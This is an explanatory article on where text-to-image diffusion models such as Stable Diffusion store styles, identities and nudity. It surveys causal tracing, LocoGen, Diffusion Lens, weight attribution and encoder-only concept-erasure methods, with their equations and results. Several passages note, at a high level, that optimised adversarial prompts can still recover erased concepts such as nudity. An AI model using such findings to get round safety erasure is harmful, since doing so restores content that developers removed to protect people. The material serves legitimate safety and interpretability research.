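# Text encoder or denoising network: where text-to-image models store styles, identities and nudity

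## How a text-to-image model divides the work between its text encoder and its denoiser

A text-to-image diffusion model uses two neural networks to generate a picture from a written prompt. The text encoder turns the prompt into a sequence of vectors, and the denoiser turns random noise into an image, step by step, guided by those vectors. These models can imitate named painters, reproduce the faces of named people and draw nudity, and since 2023 researchers have increasingly tried to remove such abilities from finished models. They have to choose which network to change, and the choice depends on what each contributes to the picture.

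Much of that research uses Stable Diffusion, an openly released family of models that began with the CompVis group in Munich. Version 1 has a denoiser of 860 million parameters and a text encoder of 123 million, according to the documentation on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Version 1.4 is a good example because it has few parts and they are easy to separate.

### From the prompt to the picture

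Suppose a user types "a house in the style of Van Gogh". A tokenizer splits the text into tokens, words or fragments of words from a vocabulary of about 49,000. It adds start and end markers and pads the sequence to a fixed length of 77 tokens. A lookup table then gives each token a vector of 768 numbers, and the encoder adds a second vector for the token's position, as Calvin University's *Stable Diffusion Deep Dive* shows in code.

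The 77 vectors pass through 12 transformer blocks. In each block, self-attention mixes information between positions, and a small feed-forward network then transforms each vector separately. A mask limits each position to information from itself and earlier positions. In the Calvin notebook, replacing the token "puppy" in "A picture of a puppy" changes the output vectors only from that position onwards. Likewise, the vectors for "a house in the style of" in the Van Gogh prompt would be the same if the prompt ended in "Monet". Only the positions of the name, the end marker and the padding after it can carry information about the painter. The encoder's output, the prompt embedding, has 77 × 768 = 59,136 numbers.

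Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the image rather than on pixels. An autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress images and restore them, represents a 512 × 512-pixel colour image as a grid of 64 × 64 cells with four numbers each, which is 48 times smaller. Generation starts with a grid of noise. The denoiser is a U-Net, a convolutional network that processes the grid at several resolutions and recombines the results. At each step, it takes the noisy grid, the current step and the prompt embedding, and estimates the noise. A sampler, a fixed formula without learned weights, then removes part of that noise. After 30 to 50 steps, the autoencoder's decoder turns the grid into the finished image.

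The prompt embedding enters the U-Net through cross-attention, a mechanism that Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, built into the denoiser for this purpose:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

Q = W_Q · φ(z_t),  K = W_K · τ(p),  V = W_V · τ(p)

Here z_t is the noisy grid at step t, φ(z_t) is the U-Net's intermediate image features, τ(p) is the embedding of prompt p, and d is the length of the query and key vectors. Each location in the image produces a query, which is compared with the 77 keys to give 77 weights that add up to one. The location then receives the weighted average of the 77 value vectors. Stable Diffusion has these layers at resolutions of 64, 32, 16 and 8, according to *Attend-and-Excite* (2023). The matrices W_K and W_V act only on text vectors, but they belong to the denoiser. Many erasure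 methods edit only these two matrices, which changes how the denoiser responds to a word without changing the text encoder.

The prompt has more influence early in denoising than late. *eDiff-I* (2022) tested this by changing the prompt partway through generation. A switch in the last 7% of denoising left the image unaltered, while a switch in the first 40% changed it completely. At the start the grid is almost all noise, and the text is the only guide to what should appear. Towards the end the text has little effect, and the denoiser mostly adds fine detail to what is already there. Some of the brushwork in a generated Van Gogh may therefore come from the denoiser filling in a half-finished picture, although the experiment did not test styles specifically.

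### Two functions and an empty prompt

Since the denoiser has no other access to the prompt, the whole model M is a composition of two functions:

M = G ∘ τ

The text encoder τ maps a prompt to a prompt embedding. The denoiser, its sampler and the image decoder, together called G, map that embedding and random starting noise to an image. If an edit to τ gives "Van Gogh" the embedding of "painting", G therefore generates an ordinary painting, even though none of its weights have changed. G still generates an image in Van Gogh's style if it receives the original "Van Gogh" embedding by another route, however τ has been edited.

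In practice G runs the denoiser twice at each step, once with the user's prompt and once with the null prompt, and combines the two predictions by a rule known as classifier-free guidance:

ε̃ = ε(z_t, ∅) + s · [ε(z_t, τ(p)) − ε(z_t, ∅)]

Here ε is the noise the denoiser predicts, ∅ is the embedding of the null prompt, and s is the guidance scale, which the Calvin notebook sets to 7.5. The term in brackets is the difference the text makes, and a scale above 1 amplifies it. Saharia, Chan and colleagues (2022) confirmed in *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* that a higher scale brings images closer to the prompt but also makes them oversaturated and unnatural.

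The null prompt is an empty string, represented as a start marker and 76 end markers. The text encoder turns these into 77 vectors, as it would for any other prompt, so the denoiser still receives a full input. CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, which also covers version 1.4, reports that the developers dropped the text from 10% of the examples during the last 225,000 training steps. The denoiser was therefore trained to generate images without information about the wanted content, which makes the null prompt a natural way to test the denoiser by itself. When p is also empty, the term in brackets is zero and the guidance scale has no effect.

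Guidance also slightly complicates M = G ∘ τ, because the text encoder τ produces both the prompt's embedding and the null embedding. Editing τ can therefore change the baseline as well as the prompt's embedding, unless the model keeps using the original null embedding.

### What CLIP and T5 could have learned about appearance

Rombach and colleagues trained their text encoder jointly with the denoiser. Stable Diffusion 1.4 instead uses the text half of OpenAI's CLIP model, with its weights fixed. This encoder was never trained to help generate images, so it must have learned anything it contributes about the look of a Van Gogh during CLIP's original training.

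Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP's text encoder together with an image encoder on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. In each batch of 32,768 pairs, training raised the cosine similarity between the image and text vectors of the true pairs and lowered it for the about one billion mismatched pairings. To succeed, the text encoder has to place "Van Gogh" near pictures of his paintings and away from those of other painters. Famous names probably occurred often in the dataset, because the search terms used to build it included the titles of much-searched Wikipedia articles.

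This information describes appearance, but only in enough detail to tell one image from another. CLIP's objective doesn't require a text vector to specify how to paint a cypress. It also compares the image with only the text vector at the end marker, whereas Stable Diffusion uses the vectors at all 77 positions. The final vectors at the other positions were never compared with an image, and the denoiser had to learn how to interpret them during its own training.

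T5, a language model from Google, was trained only on text. It learned to restore short runs of consecutive tokens that had been hidden from it. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) reports experiments on this objective in which 15% of the text was hidden. *mT5* (2020) describes the training data as about 750 gigabytes of English web pages. Such a model can learn that Van Gogh painted swirling skies in thick strokes if people wrote that he did, but its training never connects those words with pixels.

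Saharia and colleagues considered whether CLIP might suit image generation better than T5, since training on image-text pairs may well produce visually meaningful vectors. They compared frozen CLIP and T5-XXL encoders in Google's Imagen model. The two did about equally well on captions of everyday photographs, but on DrawBench, a set of 200 deliberately difficult prompts, human raters preferred T5-XXL for both image fidelity and agreement with the text. Imagen can draw corgis and Shiba Inus even though its encoder never received an image, so the look of those dogs must have come from the training of its diffusion networks.

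CLIP and T5 are still not interchangeable. *eDiff-I* conditions its denoiser on both and randomly omits them during training, so that either can work alone. With only CLIP's text vectors, the model usually got the main object right but was weak at composition, counting and lettering. With only T5, it composed images better but did worse on the objects themselves, such as dog breeds. This fits the idea that CLIP separates visual categories more finely, but the evidence is example images, and the two encoders scored about the same on COCO captions. Later models such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 also combine CLIP with T5, as *oboro* (2025) notes, so a prompt reaches the denoiser through both encoders.

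### Concept erasure and how researchers measure it

Concept erasure changes a trained model so that it no longer produces a chosen style, object, person or kind of content. Kim and Qi (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, give a general form for methods that fine-tune the denoiser. They minimise

‖ε_new(z_t, τ(erased)) − ε_old(z_t, τ(anchor))‖²

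so that the new denoiser responds to "Van Gogh" as the old one did to an anchor concept such as "painting". Encoder-only erasure aims for the same picture by other means: it changes τ until the embedding of the erased prompt approximates that of the anchor, and G stays as it was. In either case a method needs some safeguard for everything else. *A Concept is More Than a Word* (2026) describes the usual one, a second term in the training loss that holds the model's predictions for unrelated concepts in place.

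Concept erasure aims to change what a model generates, which is less than the word "erasure" suggests. In *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations*, Xie, Liu and Zhang (2025) distinguish it from machine unlearning, which tries to undo the influence of particular training examples. They also state the assumption behind erasure, that concepts occupy at least partly separate regions of the model's internal representations. Most methods so far have looked for those regions in the U-Net, according to *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026), whose own method is an exception.

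To find out whether a concept has gone, researchers generate images from a list of prompts and let a classifier f look for the concept c. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of prompts for which the edited model M′ still produces it:

ASR = (1/N) · Σ 1[f(M′(pᵢ)) = c]

The indicator 1[…] equals one when the classifier finds the concept and zero otherwise. Kim and Qi call the same fraction the "Erasure Success Rate", which is confusing because lower values mean better erasure. The fraction depends heavily on the prompts. Some studies use plain prompts, others use paraphrases, and others use strings that an algorithm has optimised to bring the concept back, with or without access to the denoiser's weights. Two ASR figures are comparable only if the attack and the classifier are the same.

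To detect nudity, researchers commonly use NudeNet, a classifier that marks exposed body parts in an image. Its counts depend on the confidence threshold they choose. The prompts usually come from I2P, a collection of 4,703 prompts that real users wrote. I2P also covers violence and other unwelcome content, so a low count of nude images over the whole set partly reflects how few of its prompts are likely to produce nudity. For styles and objects, researchers can use UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark built around pictures of ordinary objects in many artistic styles. Its classifiers check whether the erased style or object no longer appears and whether the model can still produce the others.

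Damage to the rest of the model needs measures of its own, because a model that outputs grey rectangles would have a perfect ASR. Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) passes generated and reference images through an image-recognition network, fits a Gaussian distribution to each set of features, and computes

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

from the two means μ and covariances Σ. Lower is better. The CLIP score measures how similar a CLIP model rates an image and its caption, and higher is better. Both usually rely on captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. Saharia and colleagues warn that FID does not fully track what people perceive as quality and that CLIP is poor at counting. Averages over everyday scenes can also hide local harm: a method that removes Van Gogh and spoils Monet with him may show almost no change in either score.

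### Three senses of "stored"

The claim that a model stores a style in its text encoder or its denoiser can have three meanings, and each requires a different experiment.

A component may carry the request for a concept, in which case changing what passes through it makes the concept appear or disappear. The text encoder as a whole must carry the request, because the words "Van Gogh" have no other way into G. Experiments can show which of the 12 blocks, which token positions or which layers of the denoiser transmit it. One method is causal tracing, which corrupts the prompt's subject and restores one internal activation at a time. The request can also be a fitted vector instead of a word. The Calvin notebook loads a vector that someone else had fitted to a few example pictures and substitutes it for "puppy" in "A mouse in the style of puppy", which requests a style that the prompt doesn't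 name.

Editing one component may be enough to suppress the concept. In the notation above, this means there is a τ′ for which G ∘ τ′ never generates the concept and otherwise behaves like M, or a G′ for which G′ ∘ τ does the same. The experiment changes one component, holds the other fixed, and measures ASR under attack, FID and CLIP score. A finite test can refute the claim but cannot prove it, because "never" covers every possible prompt. Success also doesn't show where the concept was stored, since an edit to one component can block access to a concept that remains in the other. Edits to τ and edits to G may both work on the same model, and a fair comparison between them needs the same erasure objective for both.

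Finally, a component may hold the information needed to draw the concept's brushstrokes, facial features or anatomy. To test the denoiser for this, an experimenter has to run G on inputs that contain little or no information about the concept's appearance. The null prompt is one such input, and a text encoder from another model can provide others. An experimenter can also search for an embedding that makes the denoiser draw the concept, but with 59,136 numbers to adjust, the search might itself put the concept's appearance into the embedding. A good control would repeat the search on a denoiser whose training data never included the concept.

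Negative results are harder to interpret. A denoiser that produces no Van Gogh under the null prompt may still be able to produce one, since his pictures make up a tiny part of its training data and would seldom appear by chance. Nudity is a more promising case for this test because, according to the CompVis model card, the training data contain adult material.

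## What causal tracing finds in each component

Causal tracing began as a method for studying language models. In 2022 Meng and colleagues used it to look for the layers of a GPT model that supply facts. As *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) explains, they corrupted a sentence's subject with noise and measured each hidden state's "indirect effect", the amount by which restoring it raised the probability of the original answer. The largest effects appeared in feed-forward layers about halfway through the model.

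Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, adapted causal tracing to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and applied it separately to the text encoder and the denoising U-Net. They concluded that knowledge of a concept is stored in one place in the text encoder and in many places in the U-Net.

### Three runs and a score

Take the prompt "airplane in the style of Van Gogh". In the clean run, the model generates an image in the normal way, and the experimenters keep the output of every layer. In the corrupted run, they add Gaussian noise to the vectors that the lookup table gives for "Van Gogh", before the encoder's first block. The other words keep their vectors, but the picture no longer has the painter's style. In the restored run, they repeat the corrupted run and overwrite the output of a single layer with its output from the clean run:

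aᵢ(corrupted) ← aᵢ(clean)

The computation continues from there. If the style comes back, Basu and colleagues call that layer a causal state for style. They then repeat the restored run with the next layer.

The researchers divided the U-Net into 70 layers, which include self-attention, cross-attention, feed-forward layers and ResNet blocks (small groups of convolutions). They restored each layer's clean output at every denoising step. The text encoder has 24 layers, one self-attention and one feed-forward layer in each of its 12 blocks. In these layers, they restored the clean output one token position at a time.

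The score for a layer is the average indirect effect (AIE), the mean over many prompts p of

|CLIPScore(x_restored, p) − CLIPScore(x_corrupted, p)|

where x is the image from each run. The corrupted image is the same for every layer, so Basu and colleagues simply ranked the layers by the CLIP score of the restored image. To set a threshold, they asked people to look at images for ten prompts per attribute and mark the restorations that were faithful to the prompt. The lowest average CLIP score among the marked layers became the cut-off. The count of causal states therefore depends on a small set of human judgments, and an effect just below the cut-off counts as none.

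The full test used 560 style captions, which combined 80 everyday objects with seven styles (Monet, Picasso, Dalí, Van Gogh, Leonardo, Michelangelo and the baroque). It also used 560 captions about colour, 168 about objects in various places and 56 about animals doing something. Basu and colleagues left out viewpoint and number because Stable Diffusion often got these wrong even without added noise, and the method works only when the clean run succeeds.

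### Many layers in the U-Net

In the U-Net, causal states appeared in many places, most densely in the up-blocks, the second half of the network, which returns the grid to full resolution. Each attribute had its own set. Restoring the first self-attention layer brought back style but not objects, colours or actions. A ResNet block in the second down-block brought back objects, a feed-forward layer in the same down-block brought back colour, and the cross-attention layer in the middle of the network brought back actions.

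The other cross-attention layers mattered less than Basu and colleagues had expected, even though text can enter the U-Net only through cross-attention. The U-Net has 16 such layers, and when the experimenters restore one, the other 15 still receive the corrupted prompt, which may outweigh the clean input to the restored layer.

The result for style is also odd. Each transformer block in the U-Net has self-attention before cross-attention, so the first self-attention layer processes the noisy grid before any text has entered at that step. If the clean and corrupted runs start from the same noise, this layer's output must be identical in both runs at the first denoising step. The outputs can differ only at later steps, when the clean run's grid already contains the beginnings of a Van Gogh. Restoring the layer at every step therefore copies features of a half-finished Van Gogh into the corrupted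 run. That would explain why the style returns, but it doesn't make the layer a likely place for the model to store the style.

Basu and colleagues also tried a harsher corruption, replacing the entire prompt embedding with noise at every cross-attention layer after the restored one. When they restored the ResNet block that had worked for objects, the right objects still appeared in the examples they show. The later layers of the U-Net can evidently finish a recognisable object without a readable prompt. This is the closest tracing comes to testing what the denoiser can draw, although the restored activations again contain whatever the clean run had already drawn.

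### One state in the text encoder

The result in the text encoder was much simpler. Only restoring the first self-attention layer at the subject's last token (the end of "Van Gogh" in the example) brought back the requested content, and this held for all four attributes. Basu and colleagues saw the same pattern in Stable Diffusion 2.1, which has a larger CLIP encoder.

The token position makes sense given the encoder's mask, because the last token of a name is the first position that can combine all the name's parts, and every later position can attend to the result. *A Cat Is A Cat (Not A Dog!)* (2024) gives the example of the prompt "a cat and a dog", where the vector for "dog" contains some information about the cat.

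The depth of the causal state is harder to interpret. Basu and colleagues contrast it with the middle layers that Meng and colleagues found in language models. That contrast is less secure than it was, since *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) rejects a single location for facts in its very title. The same paper also sets out how a transformer block works, and this suggests another reason for the early state. Each block adds the output of its attention layer, a, and of its feed-forward layer, m, to its input I:

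O = I + a + m

Restoring *a* in the first block lets the next eleven blocks process a largely repaired name. Restoring it in the fifth block repairs only one term in a sum that already contains corrupted terms from four earlier blocks, and by then the end marker and the padding have also picked up information from the corrupted name. A later layer could therefore contribute a lot to processing "Van Gogh" and still fail this test.

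Basu and colleagues' erasure method, Diff-QuickFix, provides a second piece of evidence. It removes a concept by editing the encoder's first self-attention layer, while the same edit to any of the other eleven changes little. This agrees with the tracing but isn't fully independent of it, because an edit in a later block also comes too late to stop other positions from reading the original name.

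### The single state disappears in newer models

Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024), in *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, extended the tracing to newer models. The earlier result did not hold for SD-XL, a larger Stable Diffusion model with two CLIP text encoders, or for DeepFloyd, an open model inspired by Imagen that uses T5. Neither had a single causal state in its text encoder. Only about 5% of the layers in SD-XL's U-Net were causal, and DeepFloyd's U-Net had no strong causal states.

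They infer that a single state arises only when a CLIP encoder works alone. This is no more than a reasonable guess, because it rests on one exception of each kind. In SD-XL, the method itself could explain the exception. If the noise reaches both encoders and the experimenter restores a layer in just one, the denoiser still receives a corrupted name from the other. T5 has no causal mask, so information about the subject can spread to every position in the prompt, including the words before it. Restoring only the subject's last token would then leave much of the corruption in place.

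### Giving a few layers a different prompt

Because tracing did not carry over, Basu and colleagues proposed LocoGen, an alternative that uses no noise. Normally every cross-attention layer in the U-Net receives the same prompt embedding. LocoGen gives a few adjacent layers the embedding of a different prompt, such as "a painting", while the others still receive "a house in the style of Van Gogh". If the style disappears from the image, those layers control it.

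The search tries every run of m adjacent layers. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, with 16 cross-attention layers and m = 2, that makes 15 candidates. For styles and objects, it picks the run that most lowers the CLIP score with the original prompt. For "facts", meaning prompts such as "the President of the United States", it picks the run that most raises the score with the updated answer, which was Joe Biden at the time. The experimenters use the smallest m that works well enough. They don't test combinations of layers that are far apart, because there are too many.

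| Model | Text encoder | Tracing in the encoder | Tracing in the U-Net | Layers that LocoGen finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | one CLIP | one causal state | many causal layers | style from layer 8, objects and facts from layer 6 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | one CLIP | one causal state | many causal layers | style and objects from layer 8, facts from layer 7 |
| SD-XL | two CLIP | no single state | about 5% of layers | style and facts from layer 45, objects from layer 15 |
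| DeepFloyd | T5 | no single state | no strong states | different for each prompt |

The runs are two to five layers long, even in SD-XL, which has 70 cross-attention layers. In DeepFloyd, the location depends on the concept. The run starts at layer 12 for Van Gogh's style and layer 16 for Monet's, while it starts at layer 12 for the American president and layer 6 for the British monarch.

This is compatible with the 2023 finding that cross-attention layers matter little, because a cross-attention layer can be necessary for a style without being sufficient for it. Tracing gives one layer the right information and all the others the wrong information, so it finds layers that are sufficient by themselves. LocoGen withholds the right information from a few layers and leaves it in the rest, so it finds layers that the model needs.

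When LocoGen withheld a painter's name from a few layers, it usually weakened the style but seldom removed it completely. Five evaluators compared 132 pairs of images and rated the change from 1 (none) to 5 (complete). Basu and colleagues report a verification rate of 92.58%, but this counts every rating above 1. For style, only 63.61% of the ratings were 3 or higher and 13.89% were 5. For facts, 59.17% were 5, as the president was more often fully replaced by someone else.

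The controlling layers in OpenJourney, a model fine-tuned on Midjourney images, were the same as in Stable Diffusion 1.5. Basu and colleagues take this as a sign that architecture determines their location more than training data does. But a fine-tuned model also inherits the weights it started from, which could explain the match.

*Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers* (2025) looked for styles in PixArt-α, whose denoiser is a transformer, and found that the number of blocks holding a style depends on the artist. Four blocks were enough for about 80% of the artists tested, but Picasso's style typically needed six to eight and Van Gogh's around twelve. Some of the disagreement between studies may therefore come from testing different artists.

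LocoGen locates where the request enters the denoiser, since changing the text that these layers receive changes what the rest of the U-Net draws. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, Basu and colleagues narrowed this down to individual neurons, ranking the 1,280 in the controlling layers by how differently they responded to prompts with and without an artist's name. Switching off 50 or 100 of them removed much of the style, but image quality fell as more were switched off, probably because the same neurons also contribute to other content.

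### Images from halfway through the text encoder

Toker, Orgad and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Lens*, examined the text encoder without corrupting anything. They stopped it after an intermediate layer, passed the vectors at all token positions through the encoder's final normalisation, and gave the result to the unchanged denoiser:

image = G(norm(hˡ))

Here hˡ is the encoder's output after layer l. The normalisation is part of the original model, so the method needs no extra training that might add information of its own. Toker and colleagues generated images from every fourth layer of the encoders in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and DeepFloyd. Human annotators and GPT-4V then answered over 66,000 questions about what the images showed.

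Concepts emerged gradually across layers. Common animals such as kangaroos were recognisable from about layer 8 of 24, but rarer ones such as the dik-dik, a small antelope, mostly needed the top layers. In DeepFloyd's T5, the image often showed some animal first, then a mammal, and finally the right species. In CLIP, by contrast, the first meaningful image usually already resembled the final animal, and later layers mainly refined it.

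Toker and colleagues also examined how images of 30 celebrities changed from layer to layer. Images from early layers showed a general human figure, and later layers added finer details. The facial features that made the celebrity recognisable appeared only in the final layers. Most of their main results are for DeepFloyd, so this is weaker evidence about CLIP.

Diffusion Lens shows that the text encoder's later layers add a lot to a name, even in Stable Diffusion 2.1, where Basu and colleagues had found "only one causal state", at the first self-attention layer. The two results are compatible. In a restored run, the experimenter repairs the name at the first layer, and all the later layers then process it as usual. The run's success shows that an early repair is enough when the later layers also run, but it gives no reason to think that those layers do nothing.

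The gradual picture also needs caution because the denoiser learned to interpret the encoder's final output, and an early layer may contain the right information in a form the denoiser cannot use. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) similarly argues that when a method for translating language models' hidden states into words fails in an early layer, the failure is uninformative. A recognisable kangaroo at layer 8 is therefore good evidence that the request for a kangaroo is usable by then, but a missing dik-dik is weaker evidence that the request for one is absent. An unfamiliar format can't be the whole explanation, though, because both animals pass through the same layers and denoiser. Rare names may take longer partly because the tokenizer splits them into more pieces.

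Diffusion Lens also can't show whether the encoder's final vectors describe a celebrity's face in some detail or only identify the person, because the denoiser draws every image. When a face becomes recognisable at the last layer, the encoder has by then identified the person well enough for the denoiser to draw them, but the denoiser may have learned the face during its own training.

### Scoring individual weights

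Activations change with every prompt, whereas erasure usually changes weights. Nguyen, Phan and Doan (2024), in *Unveiling Concept Attribution in Diffusion Models*, therefore estimated how much each individual weight contributes to a concept in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They began with a measure of how strongly the denoiser responds to a prompt p compared with the null prompt:

J = ‖ε(z_t, ∅) − ε(z_t, τ(p))‖²

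averaged over noisy images and denoising steps. Setting a weight wᵢ to zero and measuring the change in J would give its contribution, but doing this for hundreds of millions of weights is impractical. They used a first-order approximation instead:

contribution of wᵢ ≈ wᵢ · ∂J/∂wᵢ

This gives a score for every weight at once. In 1,000 trials with randomly chosen sets of weights, the predicted changes correlated strongly with the real ones.

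To test whether a concept depends on few weights, Nguyen and colleagues set the U-Net weights that scored highest for it to zero. Removing the top 0.1% reduced the share of images with a recognisable church from 76.2% to 1.6%, while accuracy on nine other kinds of object fell from 78.4% to 73.5%. For nudity, they scored the weights with the prompt "naked" and removed the top 0.075%. The number of body parts NudeNet detected in images generated from the I2P prompts fell from 798 to 43, and the CLIP score on COCO captions hardly changed.

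Nguyen and colleagues conclude that knowledge is localized in the U-Net, apparently the opposite of what Basu and colleagues found. The disagreement is partly about scale, because a concept can depend on a small fraction of the weights and still involve many layers. Nguyen and colleagues' procedure removes a small share of weights from each row of every linear layer, so the removed weights are spread through the whole network. In a U-Net of 860 million parameters, 0.075% could be as many as 645,000 weights.

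There are two reasons to doubt that these weights are where nudity is stored. After Nguyen and colleagues removed them, attacks that optimised a prompt with access to the model's weights still produced nudity 68 to 69% of the time, so much of the model's ability to draw it had survived. Also, the score J measures the response to the word "naked", so a weight that helps process the word can raise it as much as a weight that helps draw a body. Nguyen and colleagues removed weights from the cross-attention layers along with the rest and didn't separate these two effects.

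Removing the 0.1% of weights that most suppressed "naked" increased the detections from 798 to 991. Tracing would miss these weights because it identifies only activations that restore a concept.

This analysis did not include the text encoder, but it shows that changing the U-Net alone can suppress a concept under ordinary prompts, whatever the encoder's single causal state contributes. This weakens the argument that the encoder must be the right place to edit because tracing finds only one causal state there.

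### Why a causal state need not be a store

The clean, corrupted and restored runs use the same weights. They differ only because the experimenter adds noise to a name before it enters the text encoder. If p̃ is the prompt with the noisy name, tracing compares G(τ(p)) with G(τ(p̃)) to find points where the difference can be repaired. The weights that turn a Van Gogh embedding into brushstrokes are also present in the corrupted run, but the embedding no longer triggers them. Comparing the runs cannot identify these weights because they never change.

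Tracing could find a causal state in a text encoder that contained no information about anyone's paintings. If the encoder only assigned an arbitrary code to each name, and the denoiser had learned what to draw for each code, restoring the code for Van Gogh would still bring back his style. The real CLIP encoder has learned more about appearance than this, but the evidence for that comes from its training, not from tracing.

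Studies of language models support this narrower reading. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) treats a successful restoration as evidence that an activation carries information the model needs for its task. In text-to-image models, restoration is evidence of how information from the prompt passes through the model. Restored activations in the U-Net also carry parts of the partially generated image, but they don't identify which weights produced those parts.

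Negative results are even weaker evidence of where a model stores knowledge. Causal tracing finds no single causal state in DeepFloyd's text encoder and no strong ones in its U-Net, yet DeepFloyd can draw a dog in a forest, so it must store the necessary information somewhere. That information probably travels by several routes at once, and restoring any one of them is not enough to recover the image.

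It is also uncertain whether tracing shows where to edit. Nguyen and colleagues cite work by Hase and colleagues on language models, in which editing layers that tracing had not singled out also changed stored facts. In CLIP, tracing and editing did agree, since only the edit to the causal layer worked. But Basu and colleagues write in their 2023 paper that the concepts remain in the U-Net after this edit and that an optimised prompt could potentially still produce them.

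### Named people and nudity

Most of this evidence concerns styles and objects. The 2023 tracing prompts include no nudity and no portraits of named people. Painters' names appear only to specify a style, and restoring Van Gogh's brushwork doesn't show how the model handles his face.

For identities, the closest evidence comes from LocoGen's prompts about office-holders and the 30 celebrities in Diffusion Lens. The office-holder prompts name a position rather than a person, so they test an association between a role and a face. The model might process a person's own name differently. The celebrity images are generated from names, but Diffusion Lens produces them from intermediate encoder layers without corruption or restoration, so neither study traces a named person through the denoiser.

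Only the analysis by Nguyen and colleagues covers nudity, and it scores weights in the U-Net. They describe two earlier papers by Basu and colleagues as removing nudity, among other things, but the prompts in those papers don't support this. The closest prompt is "Painting of nude figures by Pablo Picasso", which Basu and colleagues used in 2024 to test Picasso's style. None of these studies added noise to a word such as "naked" and restored the encoder's layers one by one, so it is unknown whether nudity has a single causal state in CLIP. It may well not, because people can request nudity in many indirect ways, whereas they usually request Van Gogh's style by name.

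## Erasing concepts by editing only the CLIP text encoder

The tracing result suggests that changing only the text encoder could erase a concept with little compute. Three methods take this approach with Stable Diffusion's CLIP encoder. Diff-QuickFix calculates a new version of one matrix in the first block. Few-shot unlearning trains much of the encoder on four pictures, and HiRM trains the first block until the last block's output changes. Each takes only seconds. Diff-QuickFix and HiRM suppress styles and everyday objects well when the prompt names them, but the evidence on nudity is mixed, and there is little evidence on real people.

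### Diff-QuickFix: a closed-form edit to one matrix

Basu and colleagues designed Diff-QuickFix around the single causal state they had found, the self-attention layer of the encoder's first block. This layer has four weight matrices. W_Q, W_K and W_V combine information into one vector for each token position, and W_out transforms this vector before the block adds it to the position's input. Diff-QuickFix changes only W_out, a 768 × 768 matrix that holds about 0.5% of the encoder's weights.

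To erase Van Gogh's style, the method pairs "Van Gogh" with the anchor concept "painting". Let k be the vector that reaches W_out at the last token of "Van Gogh", and let v be the output that the original matrix W′ produces for "painting". The new matrix W should turn k into v, so that the layer's output for the painter's name matches its output for "painting". Otherwise it should stay close to W′. For N such pairs, Diff-QuickFix minimises

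Σᵢ ‖W kᵢ − vᵢ‖² + λ ‖W − W′‖²

where λ sets the price of departing from the old matrix. This is an ordinary least-squares problem with a penalty, so it has an exact solution. At the minimum the derivative with respect to W is zero:

Σᵢ (W kᵢ − vᵢ) kᵢᵀ + λ (W − W′) = 0

Moving the terms without W to the right gives

W (λ I + Σᵢ kᵢ kᵢᵀ) = λ W′ + Σᵢ vᵢ kᵢᵀ

and therefore

W = (λ W′ + Σᵢ vᵢ kᵢᵀ)(λ I + Σᵢ kᵢ kᵢᵀ)⁻¹

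Here I is the identity matrix. The calculation takes less than a second and needs neither pictures nor the denoiser.

With a single pair, the solution reduces to a simpler form:

W = W′ + (v − W′k) kᵀ / (λ + ‖k‖²)

This form also shows how the edit can cause damage. Suppose another word produces the vector x at the same point in the layer. Its output changes by

W x − W′ x = (v − W′k) · (kᵀx) / (λ + ‖k‖²)

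If x equals k and λ is small, the output becomes almost exactly v, and if x is at right angles to k, the output doesn't change. For any x in between, the output shifts in proportion to x's overlap with k. Erasing Van Gogh could therefore also weaken Monet if the two names produce similar vectors. Basu and colleagues show pictures in which Monet's style survives, so the overlap may be small in that case, but a few pictures are weak evidence.

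After the edit, the lookup-table vector for the name's last token still reaches the later blocks, because each block adds its attention output to its input. The style disappears anyway, which suggests that those blocks rely heavily on what the first attention layer adds. This fits the tracing result for the same layer.

Basu and colleagues measured erasure by the CLIP score between the erased concept and images generated after the edit. Their edit lowered the score about as much as ESD and Concept Ablation, two methods that fine-tune the U-Net. The score fell by a similar amount when they erased up to ten styles and objects in one edit, and they also report removing 50 artists' styles. These tests used ordinary prompts, so they don't measure resistance to attack.

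### Few-shot unlearning: training on four pictures

Fuchi and Takagi (2024), in *Erasing Concepts from Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Few-shot Unlearning*, took their idea from textual inversion, a technique that teaches a model a new concept from a handful of pictures. They asked whether a similar procedure could make a model forget one. A diffusion model normally learns by reducing the error in its noise predictions. Few-shot unlearning increases this error on pictures of the target, by minimising

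L = −E ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, τ(y*))‖²

Here z_t is a picture of the target with noise ε added, ε_θ is the frozen U-Net, and y* is a caption that names the target. Only the encoder τ changes. The error signal passes back through the U-Net to the encoder, so the U-Net's response to the pictures helps determine the edit, unlike in Diff-QuickFix.

This loss has no lowest value, because the prediction error can keep growing. Fuchi and Takagi therefore stop early, after four passes over the pictures for a proper name and five for a common noun. With two pictures per step, that makes eight or ten updates. The procedure takes seven to eight seconds. By their count, ESD-x, a version of ESD that trains the U-Net's cross-attention layers, takes an hour, and UCE, which edits attention weights in the U-Net with a formula, takes ten minutes.

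The method has no anchor concept, so what replaces the erased concept depends on the model and the pictures used. After erasure, "Eiffel Tower" produced other towers, "Snoopy" produced a dog, and "banana" produced something like other fruit. When Fuchi and Takagi used two pictures instead of four, the Eiffel Tower remained in some images, and when they used pure noise, it stayed clearly recognisable. With four synthetic pictures, it became a building rather than a tower.

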